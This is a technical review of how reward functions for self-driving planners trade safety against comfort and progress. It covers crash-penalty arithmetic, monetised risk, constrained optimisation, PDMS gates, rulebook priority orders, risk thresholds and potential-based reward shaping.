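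The weights matter when safety and progress conflict, as when a car has to use the oncoming lane to pass a slow vehicle. Three of the Tartu planner's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA tests happened during that manoeuvre. Three collisions are too few to blame on the weights, but this is a situation where a low crash penalty would be expected to do harm. Knox and colleagues' tests are best read as measuring the risk that a formula would allow, which may be far higher than the risk that a planner takes in its usual simulator.

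### The car that learns not to move

A large crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive, which gives designers a practical reason to keep the penalty small. Suppose an untrained car crashes on half of its trips, with a trip worth +1 and a crash worth −100,000. Driving then averages about −50,000 and parking scores 0, so training makes the car more likely to park. While parked, it gets no practice, so its driving never improves enough to score above 0. Even with a penalty of 10, driving scores better than parking only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11.

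Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it during training. With a penalty of 0.5, the same beginner averages +0.25 and keeps driving. As it crashes less often, the designer can raise the penalty to the value that suits real roads. The low early penalty is a temporary training aid and doesn't change the final reward function. Designers can also begin with a policy that already drives fairly well.

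They add that no single lenient penalty works throughout training. A penalty just large enough to discourage crashes in a beginner will be too small for a better driver, so a designer who needs a lenient penalty at the start must still raise it later.

Some newer work supports changing the weights during training. According to Saleem and Kim, an earlier system called CuRLA adds its collision penalty partway through. Their planner, CORAL, trains in five stages, with the routes getting longer as the weights shift from progress toward route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. On the longest routes, CORAL reached the goal in all 20 test drives, while two other planners did so in one and two. Without either the lengthening routes or the changing weights, CORAL's success rate fell to 55%.

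This is only indirect evidence for raising the crash penalty. CORAL's "safety" term mostly rewards driving at a suitable speed for the bend ahead, and CORAL applies its crash penalty outside the weighted sum. The test roads were also so easy that removing the planner's lidar, the laser sensor that detects obstacles, made no measurable difference.

Very large penalties can also make learning unstable, so Saleem and Kim limit the reward for each step to between −10 and 10, though they handle crashes separately. Applying the same limit to crashes would reduce a penalty of 100,000 to 10. If the penalty for a hard brake stayed at 0.1, the threshold would rise from one in a million back to 1%.

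### Tuning by trial and error

Few designers calculate what their weights imply, and designing rewards by trial and error is common well beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

They then studied the consequences in a small game. A character moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. The character becomes thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. If being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking.

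Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for this game under different training settings. The rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated, so weights that seemed excellent with one learning rate or discount factor could be poor with another.

Thirty experts then designed rewards for the same game. About 68% of them overfitted the reward, meaning that it worked better with their own training method than with others. More worryingly, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Many had treated the numbers as grades for individual moments, although the training method adds them up. Setting +5 for a good step and −10 for a crash is the same mistake. Since experts make it in a game with four numbers, they are likely to make it when designing rewards for driving too.

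A designer who watches the car drive can also miss faults that appear only in unusual places. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated designer improved a driving reward faster when software chose revealing test scenes than when it chose scenes at random or by apparent difficulty. A designer looking for hard tests would probably have skipped one of the useful scenes, a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the automated car crashed.

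Automating the search doesn't remove these problems. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write 200 reward functions for their racing game, far more than a person would try, but somebody still has to decide which results count as good.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may use it to tune temporary training rewards, as long as they stay separate from the true reward. The designer may also change the true reward if watching a car teaches them something new about what people want. Changing it just because the car is struggling to learn amounts to setting an easier task.

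A more direct method is to ask people which drives they prefer and check whether the reward function ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score that compares a person's preferences between sets of possible drives with those the reward function implies. It warns that the score will mislead designers if the stated preferences don't match what the person really believes.

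### Putting everything in money

Knox and colleagues suggest replacing arbitrary points with money. The case for doing so goes like this:

1. Any weighted sum sets a price on a crash in terms of comfort and time, whether or not the designer chose that price on purpose.
2. People can judge a price more easily if they can compare it with other prices. It is hard to say whether 10 points is enough for a crash, but $10 is plainly too little.
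3. If every attribute is already in dollars, a designer can add the terms without any further weights.
4. The important effects of a drive either have a market price, such as fuel and repairs, or can be valued by asking what people would pay for them.
5. So a planner should maximise the expected net benefit in dollars, added up over everybody whom the drive affects.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. For deaths, governments already use a *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; current version effective March 2026) gives this figure for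 analyses with a base year of 2025. Knox and colleagues cited the 2020 figure, $11.6 million.

The US Department of Transportation also puts a dollar value on time, as its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* counts injuries as fractions of a death, from 0.0028 for the mildest of five levels to 0.6682 for the most severe. At today's value of a statistical life, those old fractions would come to about $40,000 and $9.5 million.

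Measuring the trade-off in money makes the braking threshold far stricter. If a passenger would pay 10 cents to avoid a hard brake, braking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a death by more than one in 142 million. The exact value of a life makes little difference. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) used $9.1 million, with $5.2 million and $12.9 million as alternatives for analysts to test, which would put the threshold between one in 52 million and one in 129 million. In practice, no planner can reliably estimate such tiny differences in risk from a single scene.

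Even with every term in dollars, the acceptable risk depends on what the drive is compared with. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger after all other costs. Counting only deaths, the drive scores better than staying at home if the car covers more than about 7.1 million km per death. By Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate, human drivers cover about 48 million km per fatal accident, so a car nearly seven times as deadly as a human driver would still be acceptable under the formula. If the alternative were an equally convenient taxi with a human driver, the automated car would have to be at least as safe as the taxi.

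### Objections to a single price

A more basic objection is that the passenger gets the comfort while somebody else takes the risk. If sparing a passenger one hard brake is worth 10 cents, sparing passengers 142 million of them is worth as much as one pedestrian's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already weigh safety in private decisions, such as which job to take and what to buy. But the person who takes the risk in those decisions usually also gets the wage or the lower price, while a pedestrian gets nothing from a smoother taxi ride.

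A single price can be fairly defended when the risks and benefits even out over time, because all driving puts other people at risk and most pedestrians benefit from cars at some point. The defense is much weaker for a child who lives on a busy taxi route, or for anyone who can't afford the taxi. Richer passengers would also tend to pay more to avoid a jolt, so a planner that priced comfort by what each passenger would pay, but used one value for every life, would take more risks with pedestrians when carrying the rich. Designers could set one price of comfort for everyone, or limit the risk to any one person, but either would depart from simply adding up what people will pay.

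Some people doubt that a death and a jolt can be measured on the same scale. Even official bodies revise the values they assign to lives. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, but returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A planner using the doubled value would have braked for a child at half the risk required under the single value.

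Even if the designer refuses to compare safety with user satisfaction, the car still has to either brake or carry on. But the difficulty of comparing them is a reason to distrust any exact weights, and to prefer decisions that would stay the same across a wide range of weights.

Knox and colleagues point out a different problem, that some goals can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose success means arriving *and* not having a collision, and any other outcome is worth nothing. Let $A$ be 1 if the car arrives and $N$ be 1 if it has no collision, with each 0 otherwise, and let the reward be $w_A A + w_N N$. A car that stays safely parked must score 0, so $w_N$ must be 0. A car that arrives after a collision must also score 0, so $w_A$ must be 0 too. But then a safe arrival also scores 0, so no choice of weights can express the goal.

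A designer can avoid this by rewarding only a single attribute, "arrived without a collision". But a car that has already scraped a parked van can no longer earn the reward, so the formula gives it no reason to avoid hitting a cyclist next. If the simulation ends at the first collision, the designer may never see this happen.

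## Putting safety first: constraints, pass-or-fail checks and priority orders

In a weighted sum, comfort can outweigh danger. Many people think this should never happen, and that a planner should put safety first and use comfort only to choose among safe drives.

Cars on public roads already make choices of this kind. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. (A puddle can hide a hole, so the Tesla may have had a safety reason too.)

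Designers can put safety first by limiting risk, by making safety a pass-or-fail check, or by ranking the goals in order of priority.

### A limit on risk

In constrained optimisation, the planner maximises satisfaction while keeping risk below a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $S$ is the expected satisfaction, $K$ is the expected risk and $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve this is to combine the goal and the limit in one formula, called the *Lagrangian*:

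$$L(\pi, \lambda) = S(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(K(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of risk. The training method finds the best policy at the current price, checks its risk against the limit, and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(K(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes. While the risk is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the planner gives more weight to risk. If the risk falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero.

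Take a car passing a school at $v$ metres per second. In this invented example, satisfaction is $20v - v^2$, which is highest at 10 m/s, and the risk of hitting a child is $v^2$ chances in a billion. The limit is 25. At a given price, the best speed is $10/(1+\lambda)$. With a step size of 0.01, training goes like this:

| Round | Price of risk, λ | Speed (m/s) | Risk (per billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
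| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 5.3 | 28 |
| After many rounds | 1 | 5.0 | 25 |

At the end, the planner behaves exactly like one that uses a weighted sum and subtracts 1 point for each extra chance in a billion. The two differ when the passenger is late and cares twice as much about speed. With the weight fixed at 1, the car speeds up to 6.7 m/s and the risk rises to 44. With the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 2, so the car stays at 5 m/s and the risk doesn't increase.

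A limit on average risk still lets a planner offset high risk in one place with low risk in another. If it uses two streets equally often, it could take a risk of 45 on one and 5 on the other, for an average of 25. People on the first street would then bear most of the danger. A separate limit for each street would prevent this, but each limit would need its own multiplier. The car also exceeds the limit until $\lambda$ has risen far enough. In the first round it takes four times the permitted risk, which is acceptable only in simulation.

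Some planners penalise going over the limit with a fixed weight instead of adjusting a multiplier. How well this enforces the limit depends on the shape of the penalty. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, explain that a penalty proportional to the excess enforces the limit exactly if its weight is large enough and some drive can meet the limit. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the excess, very small violations are barely penalised. In the school example, any proportional penalty with a weight above 1 keeps the car at 5 m/s, while a squared penalty with a weight of 10 leaves the risk at about 25.05. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose the squared version for their planner because it made their optimisation software more reliable.

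### Gates and the arithmetic of PDMS

A gate multiplies the rest of the score, so a failure can remove the whole reward. The best-known example is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark, which many research teams also use as a training reward. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, set out the formula, which comes to:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

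- $NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 for other collisions that are its fault.
- $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't.
- $EP$ is progress, from 0 to 1.
- $TTC$ is 1 if the time to collision stays long enough and 0 if it doesn't.
- $C$ is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar measures stay within comfort limits and 0 if they don't.

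Here are the scores for several drives:

| Drive | Calculation | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Full progress, passes every check | 12/12 | 1.00 |
| Progress of 0.6, passes every check | (3 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.83 |
| Full progress, fails comfort | (5 + 5 + 0)/12 | 0.83 |
| Full progress, fails time to collision | (5 + 0 + 2)/12 | 0.58 |
| Never moves, passes every check | (0 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.58 |
| Hits a traffic cone, otherwise perfect | 0.5 × 12/12 | 0.50 |
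| Hits a cyclist and is at fault | 0 × … | 0 |

Failing the comfort check lowers the score by 2/12, the same as losing 0.4 of the progress. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers it as much as not moving. The time-to-collision check measures safety, but it is part of a weighted average with progress and comfort, so a planner can trade it against them.

The gates guarantee that a drive with a serious at-fault collision scores below every drive that passes them and earns any points. However, a planner has to choose before it knows how the drive will turn out. Suppose it can carry on, with a probability $q$ of hitting a cyclist, or brake so hard that it certainly avoids the cyclist but fails comfort. Carrying on has an expected score of $1 - q$, and braking scores 0.83. A planner that maximises the expected PDMS therefore brakes only if $q$ is above 1/6, or about 17%. Even with the terms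 multiplied, the planner still trades collision risk against comfort, and it accepts a very high risk of hitting the cyclist to avoid a hard brake.

The comfort limits are loose, so a planner should rarely face this exact choice. Zhu and colleagues tested a range of planners on NAVSIM and found comfort failures in only 0.14% of the results. Caution usually reduces progress instead. Giving up a tenth of full progress lowers the score from 1 to 0.96. Slowing down that much therefore raises the expected score only if it removes a collision risk of more than about 4%, which is still thousands of times the risk most people would accept from a taxi.

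Pass-or-fail checks also ignore differences among the drives that pass. A drive that only just meets the comfort limits gets the same 2 points as a perfectly smooth one. (A later section covers what happens when planners optimise PDMS hard.)

### Training on safety alone

One way to put safety first would be to leave progress and comfort out of the reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, with a planner called ZTRS. The planner chooses from a list of thousands of four-second trajectories and learns from the computed reward of each one, rather than by copying a human driver. The reward comes from an extended version of PDMS that adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and smooth changes between consecutive plans.

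They trained the planner with the safety terms alone, then with progress added, then with comfort added as well. All scores are out of 100:

| Reward used in training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Comfort | Smooth change between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 72.0 | 98.6 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 98.4 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 97.8 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 |

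Some of the rise from 72.0 to 82.4 is expected because the overall score includes progress. But adding progress to the reward also made the ride more comfortable, even though the reward did not yet include comfort. This is probably because many trajectories are equally safe, so a safety-only reward gives the planner no basis for choosing among them. It may then pick a slow or jerky one, or switch to a different one every half second.

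As Li, Chang and colleagues added the other goals, the shortfall from a perfect collision score grew by more than half, from 1.4 points to 2.2. They say the full reward lets the planner prioritise safety, and the other safety measures did hold steady or improve slightly. But anyone who ranks avoiding collisions above everything else would have to prefer the planner that scored 72.0.

### Progress only after safety

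Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, designed a reward that counts progress only if the drive is safe. Their planner is a model with 4 billion parameters that turns a camera image and the car's recent motion into a trajectory. A trajectory is "hard-safe" ($F = 1$) if it has no at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area and passes the time-to-collision check. Otherwise $F = 0$. With their weights, the reward is

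$$R = 2F + (1 - 0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F P$$

Here $P$ is progress and $S$ is a graded safety score, both from 0 to 1. $S$ is higher when the car keeps larger margins and when any violation comes later in the trajectory.

An unsafe trajectory receives only $S$, so its reward is between 0 and 1. A safe one receives $2 + 0.5S + 0.25P$, which is between 2 and 2.75. An unsafe trajectory therefore always scores below a safe one, however much progress it makes. The graded score also lets the planner learn from its failures. Under PDMS, a trajectory that drives straight into a car and one that clips it at the last moment both score 0, but under this reward the second can get a higher score.

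Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model with each reward:

| Training reward | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| RefineDrive's reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on PDMS raised progress but made the collision and time-to-collision scores worse. Training on RefineDrive's reward led to the same progress without those losses, and to a higher PDMS than training on PDMS. The safety gaps are only half a point to one point, so repeated training runs would make the result more convincing. RefineDrive's reward differs from PDMS in both its priority for safe trajectories and its graded safety score, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

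Another of their experiments suggests that the reward alone isn't enough. Before reinforcement learning, the full method teaches the planner to correct examples of its own failures. When Sun and colleagues skipped that step and used only the new reward, progress rose from 81.1 to 88.8, but the no-collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and the time-to-collision score from 95.4 to 94.1.

This can happen because the reward still lets progress make up for some chance of failure. A safe trajectory with a safety score of 0.6 earns 2.3 with no progress and 2.55 with full progress. If a failure would earn 0.3, going from no progress to full progress makes up for an 11% chance of failing. Under PDMS, the same gain in progress makes up for a 42% chance of a serious collision. RefineDrive's reward is much stricter, but a planner that maximises the average reward can still take risks to make progress.

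### Rulebooks

A third method is to rank the goals. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In their system, a *rule* is a function that measures how badly a drive violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order.

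The order can be incomplete. One rule may rank above another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave them unranked. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ has a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$r(x) > r(y) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the rules form a single list from most to least important, the order is *lexicographic*. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

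Picture a rulebook with three rules in a column. "Don't hit anything" is at the top, "stay on your own side of the line" is in the middle, and "don't brake harshly" is at the bottom. A car comes round a bend and finds a fallen tree in its lane. The oncoming lane is empty, and the car has three options:

| Option | Speed at impact | Time across the line | Braking beyond the comfort limit |
|---|---|---|---|
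| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| Steer around the tree | 0 | 2 s | 0 |
| Brake gently | 10 km/h | 0 | 0 |

Braking gently comes last because it is the only option that hits the tree. The other two tie on the top rule, so the middle rule breaks the tie, and braking hard comes first. If the designer had left the middle and bottom rules unranked, either of these two would be acceptable, and both would still rank above braking gently.

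Censi and colleagues closely examine what happens when a car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 for none, a car already slightly over the limit gets no further penalty for going much faster. They suggest measuring how long the car speeds, and perhaps by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down. They would also like national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities between conflicting rules.

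A priority order can be too rigid, though. In one example, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that are someone else's fault, so the car hits an object in its lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. That seems sensible, but the same order would make the car accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight bump that was its own. The designer could fix this by ranking severe harm first, whoever is at fault.

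### Making a planner follow the order

Comparing a few finished trajectories is easy, but searching for the best one is harder. $N$ pass-or-fail rules give $2^N$ combinations of passes and failures, and a planner might have to check many of them several times a second.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, start by requiring the vehicle to follow every rule. If no drive can satisfy them all, their method relaxes the lowest-priority rules and tries again, moving up the order until it finds a possible drive. The same method can judge a drive afterwards, failing it if the software can find another that violates the rules less under the priority order.

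Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, went back to a weighted sum, but with weights that grow fast enough for each rule to outweigh all lower rules combined. With three rules, the weights are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so keeping the top rule earns more than the 6.0 points for keeping the other two. A small extra term breaks ties between drives that keep the same rules. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict order of pass-or-fail rules exactly, as long as the planner knows how each drive will turn out, which Veer and colleagues assumed. A planner that had to average over possible outcomes would accept an almost 25% chance of losing the 8.1 points for the top rule in exchange for a certain 2.0 points for comfort.

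Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, built one of the newest planners of this kind. They sorted nine kinds of rule into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and gave violations weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. They used weights because the planner makes a new plan ten times a second, and a strict order would require several optimisations for each plan. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small violation in a higher one.

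They tested the planner in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers. A planner that used gates and a weighted score, much like PDMS, reached 91.5%. Giving all four tiers equal weights increased the new planner's average gap to the human drivers from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When the equal weights were all huge, the gap was 1.03 points. This suggests that the order of the weights matters more than their size.

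The evidence is modest. The confidence interval for the original gap runs from 1.07 points worse than the human drivers to 0.52 better, so it includes both of the larger gaps. The planner also did worse than the human drivers at staying on the drivable area (by 2.1 points) and off surfaces that cars can't cross (by 2.9), mainly in the hardest scenes. An average over 16 rules lets better following distances make up for leaving the road, which a priority order should prevent.

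A priority order also can't bring back options the car has already lost. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner looks only a few seconds ahead, it foresees no violation until the car is beside the truck, without enough time to finish overtaking or enough room to return to its lane. The priority order can then only select the least bad violation. The paper's planner uses reinforcement learning to anticipate such problems.

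### Whose order?

Chang and colleagues tested whether people agree with a rulebook's rankings. They wrote 19 rules and sorted them into groups, because 19 separate rules can have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. The rulebook's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes matched people's preferences 80.9% of the time. That is close to the most one could expect, since a typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

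Choosing a separate order for each scene raised agreement to about 86%. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard order favoured a sudden manoeuvre to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians were responsible for the small gap. Similarly, the order for an ambulance on duty might put progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

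Small changes to a rule's definition also affected the rulebook's choices. When the rule about the correct side of the road checked only the car's centre instead of its whole body, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs.

This is good evidence that people's priorities resemble an ordered list, but it doesn't cover the ranking of safety over comfort, because Chang and colleagues couldn't include their progress and comfort rules with the data they had. They argue that this wouldn't lower the agreement because those rules come last in their order, but that assumes people also put them last.

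### The car that stays parked

Taken literally, the view that comfort never justifies added danger would keep a car from driving at all. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a lexicographic objective as one where a tiny gain in the first priority is better than any gain in the second, however large. Every drive adds some risk, so if minimizing risk comes first, even a passenger's urgent need to get to hospital can't justify the trip.

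Even if the car had to drive, the lower priorities would almost never affect its choice, because they apply only when trajectories tie on estimated risk, and two trajectories rarely have exactly the same risk. The planner would double the length of a trip to reduce the chance of a crash by one in a trillion.

The usual solution is a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends rulebooks to drives with uncertain outcomes. Each rule has a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\gamma$, and only the excess counts as a violation:

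$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing and the threshold is 100 chances in a billion of hitting someone:

| Option | Risk (per billion) | Violation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 1 | 0 | 20 s |
| Slow down | 40 | 0 | 5 s |
| Keep going | 300 | 200 | 0 s |

Without the threshold, the car stops. With it, stopping and slowing down count as equally safe, so the car picks the option with the shorter delay and slows down. This lets it get through town, but it also takes 40 times the risk to save 15 seconds, the kind of trade the priority order was supposed to rule out.

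Setting the threshold means choosing how much risk is acceptable. A car that used the full allowance at 100 crossings a day would hit somebody about once in 274 years, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would hit somebody about every ten days. The planner would also brake hard enough to throw its passengers forward to cut the risk from 101 to 99 collisions per billion crossings, but it would not brake to cut the risk from 40 to 1, which is a much larger reduction.

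The choice of risk measure also affects safety. Suppose a trajectory has a 5% chance of a serious crash and otherwise causes no harm. A common measure is the *value at risk* at the 90% level, the smallest amount of harm that the drive has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding. Here that is zero, so the trajectory would count as perfectly safe. The *conditional value at risk* averages the worst 10% of outcomes, so it would count half the harm of the crash. Wongpiromsarn's method accepts either measure, so a rulebook with safety at the top can still allow reckless driving if the designer picks the wrong one.

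Defenders of priority orders have good answers to some of these objections. Driving always involves some risk, and a weighted sum leaves the accepted amount implicit in its weights, while a threshold expresses it in units that a regulator can understand and set. Wongpiromsarn suggests starting from a rulebook that a regulator might write and adding a risk measure to each rule. As in the school example, a passenger in a greater hurry can't make the car exceed the threshold while a safer option is available.

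The planner's choices are also easier to explain. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory does better than the chosen one on some rule, it must do worse on a rule that isn't lower in priority. An engineer can therefore point to that rule to justify the choice.

Wongpiromsarn deliberately ignores differences in risk below the threshold. Treating those trajectories as equal stops the planner from pursuing ever smaller risks and leaves room for the other goals. A designer who still wants the car to prefer a risk of 1 to a risk of 40 can add the remaining risk as a lower-priority rule. But if that rule ranks strictly above delay, the planner will again keep the car parked. The remaining risk has to be weighed against delay instead, much as RefineDrive's reward still gives safe trajectories some credit for larger margins. This brings back a weighted sum, but only risk below the threshold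 can be traded against delay.

This seems the most defensible version of putting safety first, provided the designer also limits the total risk over a year or a million kilometres. It still relies on the planner's risk estimates, which are too rough for thresholds this small. In practice, designers set thresholds for things the car can measure, such as the gap to the next vehicle or the time to collision, and have to judge how much risk those thresholds allow.

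## Rewarding results or rewarding driving habits

Shaping rewards are extra points that designers give a planner for good driving habits, to help it learn. A *habit* here is a way of driving that usually leads to good results, and a *result* is something people care about for its own sake, such as arriving or nobody getting hurt.

Two standard textbooks advise against rewarding habits. Knox and colleagues summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Most designers of driving rewards have ignored it for a practical reason.

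### Why designers reward habits

An untrained planner steers almost at random, so if it is rewarded only for parking neatly in a bay, it may make thousands of attempts without receiving a reward or learning anything. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, therefore adds rewards at every step for things such as distance and alignment, and a penalty for switching between forward and reverse. Delavari and colleagues list sparse and badly shaped rewards among the main weaknesses of driving research, and warn that oversimplified rewards can leave a planner stuck with mediocre behaviour.

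Rewarding a driving habit causes problems when the habit doesn't produce the intended result. One 2019 formula gives 0.5 points for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. If the driver alongside starts to swerve, moving a lane away loses 0.25 points. Counting only the lane-change and collision penalties, the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points. Passengers would accept a lane change for a smaller reduction in risk than that. The designers presumably wanted to discourage pointless weaving, but the penalty applies equally to a sensible escape.

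A fuel cost, like a reward for a driving habit, can discourage a manoeuvre that would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that fuel is something people really pay for. With the right weight, it would almost never outweigh a collision, and a planner that gives up some fuel for some safety improves the drive as a whole. Points for a habit have no value to anyone, so a planner that sacrifices safety or time to collect more of them makes the drive worse.

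Shaping can also make the planner learn faster while worsening the best driving it could ever learn, and the faster learning can hide this harm. In a 2018 racing project, the reward penalised distance from the middle of the track. The researchers noticed that their cars stuck to the middle and so missed the fastest line through the bends.

### How common shaping is

Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues surveyed, at least 13 shaped their rewards, meaning that they rewarded driving habits as well as results. These habits included steering straight, staying out of the oncoming lane and keeping the turn signal off. Two more papers arguably did the same. One rewarded driving in the right-hand lane when it was free, which is a legal requirement in some US states and only a habit in others.

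Knox and colleagues examined 8 of the 13 closely. None of the 8 specified which part of its formula was shaping and which was the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping was safe to add. Only two acknowledged using shaping. Five didn't report the return of their trained planners, so when a car crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether the planner had failed to optimize the formula or had optimized a formula that favored such driving.

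Knox and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, and their papers date from 2020 or earlier. But the practice continues in newer work. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a planner in the CARLA simulator with penalties for leaving a reference path, pointing away from it and driving at any speed other than 5 m/s. The planner loses 10 points per step for being 1 metre to the side of the path, and 500 for a collision. A car that moves over by a metre for 50 steps to give a cyclist room therefore loses as many points as it would for a crash.

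### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping is provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints to a reward function without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look promising. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in potential:

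$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose the middle of the lane has a potential of 2 and the edge has a potential of 0, with no discounting. A car that moves over for a cyclist loses 2 points, gets nothing while it is at the edge, and regains the 2 points when it moves back, so it loses nothing overall. If it instead earned an ordinary bonus of 2 points per step for being in the middle, it would miss out on 60 points during three seconds at the edge, at ten steps a second.

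The general proof works by cancellation. Over a drive with four states, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_3)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same happens for a drive with any number of states $T$:

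$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the final state always has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The planner does not control its starting state, so the shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

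Cancellation also prevents a program from accumulating reward by going in circles. In an early experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collected points on every lap. If the reward had come from a potential, moving away would have lost the points gained by moving closer. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that did not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not come from a potential may change the best policy.

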